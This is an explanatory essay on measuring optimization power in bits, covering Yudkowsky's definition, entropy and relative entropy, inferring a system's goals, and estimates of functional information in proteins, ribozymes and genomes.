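# Measuring Optimization Power in Bits, and Why Cumulative Selection Builds Complex Structure

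## What does it mean to say that a result is too improbable to be chance?

Optimization power measures, in bits, how improbable a result would have been if nothing had steered events towards it. The measure applies to any process that searches among possibilities and finds unusually good ones, such as natural selection, an engineer's design work or a training algorithm, which adjusts a computer program until it performs well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its usual form in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

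It is an old puzzle how things like eyes, watches and working programs can exist in great numbers when nearly every other arrangement of their many parts would be useless. A program will not run if its characters are scrambled. The biologist Richard Dawkins observes in *Explaining the Very Improbable* (1996), the opening chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker*, that the cells of a swallow thrown together at random will not fly.

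The theologian William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that anyone who found a watch on a heath would have to infer a watchmaker, and that an eye calls for the same inference. The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance origin of the first living cells to a whirlwind that blows through a junkyard and assembles a working Boeing 747. Korthof (1999) traced Hoyle's comparison through decades of books and found that many later writers mistook it for an argument about evolution in general.

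Dawkins agrees with Paley that living things need a special kind of explanation, and rejects only the explanation Paley gave. Dawkins writes that however many ways there are of being alive, there are vastly more ways of being dead. Expressing "vastly more" as a number requires some mathematical tools.

### Search space, ordering and baseline

The search space is the set of all results a process could produce. An ordering ranks those results from worse to better. The baseline distribution gives the probability of each result without optimization.

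Suppose a bag holds eight tokens numbered 1 to 8, and higher numbers are better. The tokens are the search space, and their numbers give the ordering. In the baseline distribution, a blind draw gives each token one chance in eight. A friend draws token 7. A blind draw would do at least that well one time in four, by producing either 7 or 8.

The answer changes with the preference ordering and the contents of the bag. If the friend wanted an even number, the ordering has only two ranks, and token 7 is as bad as token 1. If the bag holds seven copies of token 8 and one of each other token, a blind draw produces an 8 half the time, so drawing one is unremarkable.

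An ordering doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of its craters. Lower positions count as "better" here, even though the probes have no preferences. The ordering shows which of two results is better, but not by how much.

The baseline is harder to choose, because results become less surprising the more an observer assumes about the system. An observer who knows only that the planet is round would be surprised that the probes gather in a few places, but one with a map of the craters would expect it because of gravity. Altair describes a similar choice for a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. One could spread the baseline evenly over all the space that contains both planets, or only over the orbits that the rocket's fuel allows,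 and arrival on Earth is much less improbable on the narrower baseline. A figure in bits therefore means little unless its author states the baseline.

### Bits, entropy and relative entropy

Each bit halves the possibilities once. In the bag of eight, tokens 5 to 8 are the top half, so doing at least as well as token 5 is worth one bit. Doing at least as well as token 7 puts the result in the top quarter and is worth two bits, and getting token 8 is worth three. In general, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, or equivalently −log₂ p. One chance in 1,024 is 10 bits, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. One in a million is just under 20 bits, and one in a trillion is just under 40. Optimization power is the number of bits for the event "a result at least as good as the one reached".

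Bits are convenient mainly because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The probabilities of independent events multiply. In an example from the mathematician Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), one die shows an ace one time in six, and two dice both show aces one time in 36. In bits, each ace counts for about 2.585, so two aces count for about 5.17.

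Hoyle's calculation rests on the same rule. Hoyle put the chance of obtaining some 2,000 enzymes, the proteins that drive a cell's chemistry, at one in 10^40,000. That is about 133,000 bits, or 66 bits per enzyme added up 2,000 times. The sum is right if all the enzymes had to appear independently in one random trial. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Korthof quotes, replied that "no biologist imagines that complex structures arise in a single step". So the 133,000 bits measure how improbable a cell is under one particular baseline, not under whatever process actually produced cells. Korthof also cautions that selection can improve life once life exists, but whether it can account for the first cell is a separate problem.

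Two further quantities describe whole distributions instead of single events. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average number of bits that the outcome of an uncertain event carries:

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

In an example from Yudkowsky, a single switch will decide whether the world survives. If positions 1 and 0 are equally likely, the switch's entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If position 1 has probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. If somebody forces the switch to 1, the entropy falls to zero. The second law of thermodynamics still holds, because removing the original one bit of entropy from the switch pushes at least that much into the surroundings, for instance as waste heat. People accept the heat because they care only about the switch.

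Entropy takes no account of the ordering. A switch jammed in the fatal position also has an entropy of zero. Nor does entropy involve a baseline, and for that one needs relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Let Q be the untouched switch, with chances of 0.5 each, and let P be the switch after someone has interfered, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Then D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits. The departure of Q from P is different, at 0.74 bits.

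Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler were cryptanalysts when they published the idea in 1951, and as The Grand Locus recounts in *Focus on* (2019), they called it information for discrimination. The old name explains the number. Each look at the altered switch yields on average 0.53 bits of evidence that it is no longer the fair one, so ten independent looks yield about 5.3 bits, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. (Usage varies: the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Kullback Leibler information*, gives the name "relative entropy" to the negative of this quantity.)

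In simple cases, relative entropy gives the same answer as counting halvings. If a person always draws token 7 or token 8 from the bag, each half the time, the relative entropy of their draws with respect to blind drawing is exactly 2 bits.

### Why the exact result proves nothing

A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so any order a shuffle produces had a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67, or 226 bits. The same is true of every shuffle, so this figure alone is not evidence that an order didn't arise by chance.

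Laplace observed that drawing the number 475813 from an urn of a million numbers seems ordinary, while drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls seems extraordinary, even though the two draws are equally improbable. The white ball seems extraordinary because people sort the balls into two classes, white and black, and the white class is tiny. They don't sort the numbers into classes. Dawkins makes the same point with a bicycle lock of 4,096 positions. Any position that comes up on a random spin is a 12-bit event, but only 1207 opens the lock, and the manufacturer fixed that number before anybody touched the wheels.

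Asking for "a result at least this good" uses the ordering to define such a class. Under the baseline distribution, results worth 10 bits or more then come up, on average, at most once in 1,024 trials, and results worth 20 bits or more at most once in about a million. This limit doesn't hold if we count the bits of the exact outcome, because every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an extremely improbable order.

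One can cheat by choosing the ordering after seeing the result. Dawkins imagines a philosopher who complains that biologists do this when they judge a swallow by its flying and a whale by its swimming, since a random lump of cells might also turn out to be good at something. Dawkins answers that the standard for living things is much less flexible. An organism must stay alive long enough to reproduce, and random lumps of cells fail at this however generously we interpret it.

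The worry is more serious for systems in general. Altair concedes that one can take whatever path a system followed, declare that path to be the ordering, and so make anything look like a strong optimizer. Yudkowsky responds by counting the bits needed to state the ordering. If a coin gives a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails, one could suppose that a mind wanted that exact string, but stating what the mind wanted takes about as many bits as stating the string, so the supposition doesn't shorten the description. An ordering is useful when it is short to state and predicts a lot.

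Even with an honest ordering, a small probability under chance has to be compared with the probability under another explanation. Laplace's other example is a table on which letters spell "Constantinople". That order is no less possible than any other, and if the word belonged to no language, nobody would find it remarkable. We reject chance because a person is far more likely to have laid the letters out that way. The 14 letters have about 3.6 billion distinct orders, so the probability of getting this one by chance is about 1 in 3.6 billion, or 32 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that people arrange the letters on only one table in a thousand, and that such a person picks this word only one time in ten thousand. Deliberate arrangement is still about 360 times as likely as chance to be the explanation.

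An improbable result can also be evidence against an optimizer. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay supposed that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. Under that assumption, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 trials. "Too improbable to be chance" is shorthand for a comparison between chance and another explanation that makes the result more likely, and the number of bits does not identify that explanation. Paley was right that chance could not account for the eye, but he was wrong to treat a designer as the only alternative.

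### Terms from population genetics

Much of the evidence about search comes from living things, where the candidates are genomes. A genome is an organism's complete hereditary sequence, usually of DNA, which is a long string of four chemical letters. Genomes of length L form a search space of 4^L sequences, and if the baseline makes all four letters equally likely, specifying one position takes two bits. A mutation is a change in the string, often a copying error at a single position. Recombination joins stretches of two parents' genomes in one offspring, which can combine mutations from different lineages. The ordering ranks genomes by fitness, the number of offspring a genome's carrier can expect to leave, usually relative to the rest of the population.

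Under natural selection, variants that raise fitness tend to become more common from one generation to the next. Variants also become more or less common by chance, because some carriers leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes. Biologists call this genetic drift. Drift alone can bring a variant to fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. In a population with N copies of the genome, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of eventually becoming fixed. Fixation alone therefore does not show that selection favoured a variant.

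### Improbability and effort

The owner of Dawkins's bicycle opens the lock on the first attempt, while a thief who tries the positions in order needs about 2,000 attempts on average. Both end up with an open lock, so both results measure 12 bits against the baseline of one random spin. They differ in search effort, which is the trials, generations, computation or energy that a search uses.

Several early readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought this was a defect. One objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and seems to reflect little more than the size of the problem. Another compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. A random pick could be equally unlikely to land on the highest point in either landscape, but a climber on the single hill only has to keep going up. Yudkowsky replied that the measure counts how much of the space is as good as the result and leaves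 out how that space looks to a particular searcher, because a problem that one mind solves easily may defeat another. The amount of effort can also depend on whose work is counted. The programmers of the chess machine Deep Blue only had to build it once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game.

The number of bits determines roughly how many trials a result takes only under blind sampling, which draws each candidate independently of earlier ones. A result worth k bits then takes about 2^k trials. Ten bits require about a thousand trials, and a hundred bits require about 10^30, more than any population or computer could make. Cumulative selection can reach the same hundred bits with far fewer trials because each round varies the survivors of the round before.

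## How can the strength of an optimization be measured in bits?

Given an ordering and a baseline distribution, the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* has three steps. Rank the outcomes from worst to best. Add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one reached, including that outcome itself and any that tie with it. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. For an outcome x with baseline probabilities p,

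OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every y at least as good as x

If all outcomes are equally likely, the sum can be found by counting the outcomes at least as good as the one reached and dividing by the total. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, like token 7 in the bag of eight. The third best scores about 1.4 bits, and the worst scores zero because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

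An outcome scores lower when other outcomes tie with it. In Altair's example, someone tosses a fair coin three times and wants as many heads as possible. Only one of the eight sequences has three heads, so three heads score 3 bits. Four sequences have at least two heads, so two heads score only 1 bit. With more tosses, the score rises slowly at first and then steeply as the number of heads increases. In 100 tosses, 60 heads score about 5 bits, 80 heads about 31, and 100 heads 100.

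When outcomes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum:

OP(x) = −log₂ ∫ p(y) dy, taken over every y at least as good as x

Suppose a marble is equally likely to stop anywhere on a track one metre long, and stopping closer to the left end is better. Each exact stopping point has probability zero, but the probability of stopping at least that close to the left end can be calculated from the length of that stretch of track. If the marble stops one millimetre from the left end, the probability of a result at least that good is 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to about 10 bits.

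Suppose a switch with two positions decides whether the world survives. If both positions are equally likely at baseline, forcing the switch into the right one takes −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of optimization, regardless of the stakes. If the switch already had a 90% chance of being in the right position, forcing it there takes only 0.15 bits.

A third example comes from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The owner of a messy room gives it one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy if left alone. If the owner puts a cleaning robot in the room and the room ends up tidy, that outcome is worth 11 bits of optimization.

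Understanding the robot better doesn't change its score, because the baseline describes the room without the robot. The example was a reply to a participant who found it odd that a measure of optimization should depend on surprise, since a machine we understood completely would never surprise us and so would seem to score zero. The score rises if we become surer that the room would have stayed messy without the robot. Anyone who doubts a guess about what would have happened can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same mess many times with the robot and many times without it. They would need several thousand runs without the robot to estimate a chance as small as one in 2,048.

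### From outcomes to actions

A good outcome may be due to luck. Suppose a person picks one of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) lottery tickets at random, and it is the only winner. Relative to random picking, the win measures 24 bits, although the person did nothing to make it likely.

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, write out a version that scores the action instead. Let p_a be the distribution of outcomes that action a produces. The power of the action is the average score of its outcomes:

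OP(a) = Σ p_a(x) OP(x), summed over all outcomes x

Picking a lottery ticket at random has an expected power of about a millionth of a bit. A robot that tidies the room nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it messy has an expected power of 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9 bits.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same proposal after thinking about machines that solve puzzles. The reader's puzzle has eight positions, and the machine always leaves it in either the best position (3 bits) or the second best (2 bits). In three attempts it scores 2, 2 and 3. Bits from independent puzzles add up, so the total is 7 and will keep growing as the machine runs. The average describes the machine better, but three attempts are a small sample. If the machine's true chance of reaching the best position is 9,999 in 10,000, its expected power is almost 3 bits, and the average of 2.33 was bad luck.

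mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that expected power is zero only when the action makes the worst outcome certain, so even a blind draw scores above zero. It averages 1.09 bits over eight ranked outcomes and 1.44 bits on a continuous scale. Altair expects comparisons between two states to be more useful than the score of a single state. Moving from the fourth best of eight outcomes, worth 1 bit, to the second best, worth 2 bits, gains one bit, and moving back loses it.

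*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses "optimizing power" for a different quantity, a setting that controls how sharply a process favours higher-valued states. At zero, the process leaves the initial probabilities unchanged. In the paper's four-state example, a setting of 10 makes the best state much more likely than the others. The setting is not in bits and doesn't measure how improbable a result was.

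### Entropy relative to an ordering

Yudkowsky also interprets the score as a difference in entropy. If there are N equally likely outcomes, their entropy is log₂ N bits. If we learn that the outcome is one of the W outcomes at least as good as x, the remaining entropy is log₂ W bits. The difference, log₂(N/W), is the optimization power of x. For the second best of eight outcomes, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Yudkowsky calls this difference the negentropy of the system relative to the ordering. As x improves, W shrinks, so the entropy relative to the ordering falls.

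The total physical entropy doesn't fall, because the bit removed from the switch goes into its surroundings. For example, suppose a nearby particle has two states, 0 and 1. At first the switch could be in either position, but we know the particle is in state 0, so the pair has two possible states and one bit of entropy. Somebody then forces the switch to 1 by a process that leaves the particle in state 0 or 1, depending on the switch's earlier position. The pair still has two possible states and one bit of entropy, but all the uncertainty is now in the particle. In Yudkowsky's version, the particle is a photon of waste heat that flies off into space.

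Anyone who ranks outcomes by the switch alone has gained a bit, but someone who cared about the state of every photon as much as about the switch would only have exchanged one uncertainty for another. Yudkowsky concludes that the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible for a being whose preferences were maximally disordered. One reader wondered whether another mind, noticing only the photon, might conclude that something trying to make photons had hit the switch by accident. The definition allows this, because ranking outcomes by photons is as legitimate as ranking them by switches.

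### Surprise and evidence

Optimization power also measures how surprising a result would be without an optimizer. Yudkowsky infers that highly optimized results are strong evidence of an optimizer.

The reader who imagined an optimizer that always achieves at least 100 bits objected that this repeats a mistake people make with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if only chance is at work. Optimization power is likewise based on a "tail area", the total probability of the actual result and all the better results that didn't happen. The strength of evidence depends instead on a likelihood ratio, the probability of the actual result if an optimizer is present divided by its probability if none is. The 100-bit optimizer never produces a 10-bit result, so the likelihood ratio for such a result is zero.

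The tail area can also understate the evidence. Suppose a working machine always takes token 7 from the bag of eight. Token 7 has probability 1 if the machine is working and 1/8 under a blind draw, so seeing it provides 3 bits of evidence that the machine works. The optimization power of that result is only 2 bits, because two of the eight tokens, 7 and 8, are at least as good as token 7.

The reader conceded that the argument works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. For example, if results vary continuously in quality and an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 200 bits, it has a 1/200 probability of scoring between 10 and 11 bits. The probability of such a score by chance is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 to 1, far less than the 1,024 to 1 that one might infer from the tail area.

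In general, a score between k and k + 1 bits provides about k − 6.6 bits of evidence under these assumptions. Each extra bit of optimization power adds one bit of evidence, but we subtract a fixed 6.6 bits because we don't know how strong the optimizer would be. If optimizers are so rare that only one system in a million contains one, the score has to reach about 27 bits before an optimizer becomes the more likely explanation. So the objection is correct, but it matters most when we already know a lot about how strong the optimizer would be, and a large score is still strong evidence when we know little.

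### Working out what a system is optimizing for

All these calculations assume that we know the ordering. An observer who meets an unfamiliar machine has to infer what it is for. In Yudkowsky's account, the observer uses some of the evidence to infer that there is an optimizer, some to identify its goal, and some to estimate its power. The inference is worthwhile only if it then predicts enough of the remaining evidence to make up for the evidence already used.

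The minimum-message-length principle makes this precise. Under this principle, we prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message, counting both the bits that state the hypothesis and the bits that describe the observations using it. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so a hypothesis that assigns high probability to the observations lets us describe them in few bits.

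Suppose it takes 40 bits to say that a machine reliably tidies rooms. Without that statement, each tidy room takes 11 bits to report. Three tidy rooms take 33 bits, so reporting them individually is still shorter than stating the goal. Four take 44 bits, which makes stating the goal shorter. After ten rooms, attributing the goal to the machine has saved about 70 bits.

Attributing a goal to a system must also be more useful than any description that doesn't mention goals. There is no point in saying that a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always lands heads. According to Yudkowsky, goals are useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The robot meets this condition if it starts from a different mess each time, takes a different route, and still leaves the room tidy.

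In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires. The test compares describing a system as a "device", which follows rules that map inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which pursues a goal. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives the probability that the system is an agent.

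A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than by a goal, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a mechanical description would mostly be a huge list of numbers.

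Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. In the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes random errors at some unknown rate. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path took 26 bits to encode with the device description and 16 with the agent description, which makes an agent over 900 times as likely as a device.

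Listing the moves takes 2 bits per move because there are four directions. The table compares this with both descriptions and gives the scores in bits.

| Behaviour of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Listing every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 26 | 54 | 50 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 121 | 104 | 132 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 204 | 208 | 200 |

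Attributing a goal to the circling triangle describes its path less well than listing its moves. A goal does shorten the description of the roundabout route, even though that route took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough. Neither description helps with random moves, but the test allows only these two options and gives the device description a probability of 92%.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description took 133 bits and the device description took 93. When the goal could change along the way, the agent description took only 44 bits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether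 agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

### Why the shortest description may give the wrong goal

Even when it is useful to treat something as an agent, the shortest description may not reveal what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a "planner" turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function given a suitable planner.

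Choosing the simplest pair may not give the right one, because some absurd pairs are very simple. The person might want nothing and act from fixed habit, want at each moment to do exactly what they are doing, or hate everything they do and always choose what they hate most. Each of these accounts takes barely more bits than a description of the behaviour alone. A sensible account, in which the person has recognisable goals and particular biases, must also describe those biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue makes it longer.

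Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an account of about the same length but with opposite preferences. This would make a measurement of optimization power unreliable, since the best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits under one ordering and zero under its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. They suggest that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The grid-world test avoided the problem by assuming a simple planner and allowing only four goals.

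Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) reaches a related conclusion by imagining a visitor to an alien planet who finds a metal machine full of meshing gears. The visitor doesn't know what the machine is for but is sure that something designed it. Yudkowsky explains that many different goals create the same smaller problems. Anything with a lasting purpose needs durable parts, and metal is durable. Gears transmit force, whatever the force is for, and most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart. But this reasoning assumes that the aliens' goals are fairly orderly and don't change at every moment. If every conceivable goal were equally likely, a clump of dirt would be as good a candidate for a designed machine as the gears.

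Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) suggests looking for optimization without first guessing the goal. It proposes that a system that ends up in an unusually compressible state probably got there by something other than chance. An object's compressibility can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of it. For example, a sequence of coin tosses that matches the binary digits of pi looks random, but a short program can print it, and anybody who noticed the match would stop believing that the coin was fair. Dingle and Hutter's *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) offers some support for Altair's proposal, arguing that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple.

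But simple objects also form without a designer. One reader of *Recognizing Intelligence* compared a heap of mud with a grain of salt shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. The mud would take far more information to specify exactly, yet the salt is much better evidence of a craftsman, because salt naturally forms cubes, which are just as easy to describe.

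## How many bits do working molecules and genomes contain?

Nobody can rank every possible protein from worst to best, as one can rank eight tokens in a bag. But chemists can make trillions of random molecules and estimate how many of them do a given job. In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure for such results, called functional information. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines it as

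I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

Here E is a level of performance at some function, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well.

This is the formula for optimization power, with configurations ranked by how well they perform the function and a baseline that makes all of them equally likely. The probability of doing at least as well as E is therefore the fraction F(E).

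The 2007 paper illustrates the formula with a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might a few misspellings. If about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible messages work, the functional information is log₂(26^10/1,000), or about 37 bits.

The number of bits always depends on the function being measured. An RNA molecule that speeds up one chemical reaction may score well for that reaction and zero for most others. The measure is undefined if no configuration can perform the function. It also can't be calculated from a single sequence, because it depends on how well all the other sequences perform.

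Computer programs are easier to survey than molecules. The same paper tested up to ten million random programs at a time in Avida, a simulated world of short programs. About one in a thousand programs of around 100 instructions could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which corresponds to 10 bits. Performing an operation more often took more bits, but the increase was uneven. Among programs of 300 instructions, for example, the number of bits always jumped between 48 and 49 repetitions of one logical operation. The paper suggests that programs can do the task in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum number of repetitions, so the number of working programs drops suddenly past each maximum.

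### Counting molecules that work

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things use 20 main kinds of amino acid. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10^12 random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it so they could copy and read the sequences they kept. They then passed the proteins over a column of ATP, copied the sequences of those that stuck, and repeated this.

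Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that 6.2% of the library bound the column after eight rounds. Keefe and Szostak found four new ATP-binding proteins that resembled neither each other nor any known protein. They estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, which is 37 bits. There are about 10^104 proteins of the length they tested, so at this frequency about 10^93 of them would bind ATP.

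The estimate is rough, but a tenfold error in the count changes it by only 3.3 bits, because bits are logarithmic. If the procedure had lost no working proteins, four out of 6 × 10^12 would be one in 1.5 trillion, or 40 bits.

Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help bind ATP, so proteins on their own may succeed less often. Brem also describes one in 10^11 as the frequency of "any given biological activity", but the experiment tested only ATP binding, and other activities may be much rarer or more common. Speeding up a reaction seems harder than binding, yet Seelig and Szostak obtained a new enzyme from a library of 4 trillion small proteins, according to Pohorille's *Potential Origin of Primordial Protein Enzymes* (2007).

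The bit count also depends on which amino acids the sequences are built from. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains with Different Limited Sets* describes a search for working versions of a small protein module in two libraries, each built from a different subset of the amino acids. Working versions became more common in one library after three rounds of selection, but not in the other after five. Both searches were for the same function, so the difference came from the baseline set of sequences.

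Better performance should require more bits, and experiments with RNA suggest roughly how many. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA that can fold into working shapes. *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a molecule similar to ATP. Binding ten times as tightly required about 10 more bits, which makes the tighter binders about a thousand times rarer.

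A later study, whose abstract appears on Proteopedia, compared a GTP-binding RNA of about 45 bits with another RNA of about 35 bits that binds its target less tightly. Both hold their targets in much the same way, but the 45-bit molecule has many more contacts between its own bases (the chemical letters of RNA). The extra bits seem to improve binding mostly by keeping the molecule's own shape steady.

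### A maximum for one self-reproducing RNA

Lambert, Opuu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the space of self-reproducing ribozymes using generative models*, studied a more demanding function. A ribozyme is an RNA that speeds up a chemical reaction. The one they studied, from the bacterium *Azoarcus*, is 197 bases long and can join fragments of itself into a complete new copy. There are about 10^118 RNA sequences of that length, too many for random sampling to work.

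Lambert and colleagues therefore started from the known ribozyme and tested how far they could change it. With 10 random mutations, only about 1% of the variants still worked. They also trained a statistical model on 815 related natural RNAs to capture which bases occur at each position and which pairs of positions tend to change together. They used the model to generate new sequences, then made and tested them. Even at 60 mutations from the original, at least 1% of these sequences worked.

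To turn this percentage into a count, they used the entropy of the model's distribution to calculate how many different sequences it could propose. A source with H bits of entropy behaves much like a uniform choice among 2^H sequences. At 60 mutations, the model could propose about 10^41 sequences, and one per cent of that is about 10^39 working sequences. In a second batch of 1,000 designs at the same distance, 22 worked.

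The main test measured whether an RNA could exchange short fragments and attach one to its own end, as a proxy for self-reproduction. Of 17 designs that passed, more than 60% also assembled copies of themselves from fragments. Reducing the count of functional RNAs by 40% to account for the others would add less than one bit to the functional information.

If 10^39 of 10^118 sequences can reproduce themselves, the fraction is one in 10^79, which corresponds to about 262 bits of functional information. But 10^39 is a minimum, because the search covered relatives of one ribozyme and stopped where successes became too rare to detect. Any further self-reproducers would make the fraction larger and the number of bits smaller, so 262 bits is an approximate upper limit.

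This maximum may be far too high. Using random mutations alone, the same study could establish only about 10^20 working sequences, which would have set the maximum at 326 bits. A better search method lowered the maximum by 63 bits, although nothing about RNA had changed. If the true number of self-reproducers were 10^100, they would require only 60 bits.

### Could chance have found the first replicator?

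Blind sampling would need about 10^79 trials to find a 262-bit replicator. The physicist Paul Higgs argues that finding a replicator by chance was much easier than this. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) reviews the theory that early life used RNA both to store hereditary information and to speed up reactions.

Part of the review answers Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, who calculated the odds against a working protein of 150 amino acids. He started with an estimate that one such sequence in 10^74 works, which is 246 bits. He then added 149 bits for getting every chemical bond of the right type and 150 bits for getting every amino acid in the same one of its two mirror-image forms, for a total of about 545 bits. He calculated that the whole history of the universe allows at most 10^140 attempts, enough to find a result of about 465 bits.

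Higgs accepts this logic but disputes the numbers. The first working molecules were probably RNAs, which have four kinds of bases instead of the 20 kinds of amino acids in proteins, and they could have been short. Higgs also argues that copying simple RNA strands would have made their bonds uniform and favored one mirror-image form before any ribozyme appeared, which removes most of the remaining bits. This argument rests mainly on computer models, and Higgs says it still needs to be shown in experiments.

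QT45, a recently discovered ribozyme only 45 bases long, can copy both itself and its complement, the matching strand that serves as a template. Even if only one sequence of that length worked, finding it would take 90 bits of optimization. About 30 tonnes of random 45-base RNA would contain as many molecules as there are possible sequences of that length.

Many sequences can do the same job. Higgs estimates how many by counting the constraints on a ribozyme's structure. A base that must be one particular letter adds 2 bits. A pair of bases that must match also adds about 2 bits, because only 4 of the 16 possible combinations are standard matches. Extra bases do no harm in some parts of the structure, and if there are a thousand ways to insert them, the total falls by about 10 bits. For several simple ribozymes, including one that cuts RNA, Higgs estimates that one in 10^12 or 10^13 sequences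 works, which is 40 to 43 bits.

A typical laboratory search begins with about 10^15 random RNAs, which should include a hundred to a thousand of these ribozymes. Experimenters have recovered many kinds of ribozymes from such pools. This is strong evidence that chance can produce simple ribozymes, and it doesn't depend on Higgs's arithmetic.

The case for a first replicator is weaker. Higgs's frequencies are for ribozymes with simpler functions than copying RNA, and experimenters improved the known RNA-copying ribozymes through many rounds of selection. Ribozymes that copy RNA as well as these may be rarer in a random pool than the simpler ones.

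A lone copier also couldn't copy itself, because it would need a second copy to work on and the complementary strand as well. Higgs concludes that RNA must have been replicating without ribozymes before the first copier appeared. Chemists have shown single steps of such copying, but they haven't yet kept it going over many generations. Ribozymes like the one from *Azoarcus* don't need a general copier, but something has to keep supplying their fragments.

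### From molecules to genomes

Biologists estimate the functional information of a whole genome by studying genomes that already work and seeing which positions are free to vary. They can't measure it by sampling random genomes, because a bacterial genome with 5 million positions has 4^5,000,000 possible sequences, and almost none of them would produce a living cell.

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define physical complexity as the amount of information a genome holds about its environment. To estimate it, they compare the members of a well-adapted population one position at a time. Mutation scrambles the positions that don't matter, while selection removes most changes at those that do. If H(i) is the entropy of the letters found at position i, the complexity in bits is

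C = Σ (2 − H(i)), summed over all positions

A position where every member has the letter A contributes 2 bits. A position split evenly between A and G contributes 1 bit, and one where all four letters are equally common contributes 0 bits.

An organism's complexity depends on where it lives. Adami and colleagues mention *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease. Its complexity is a little under a million base pairs (DNA positions) in an airway, but almost zero in most other places, because it can't survive there. They also measured a gain of roughly six instructions' worth of information, or 29 bits, in a population of Avida programs over about 200 generations.

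Physical complexity and functional information are closely related. In *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, Adami and C G (2021) subtract the entropy of the sequences that work from the entropy of all possible sequences. If the working sequences are all equally common, the difference equals Szostak's functional information.

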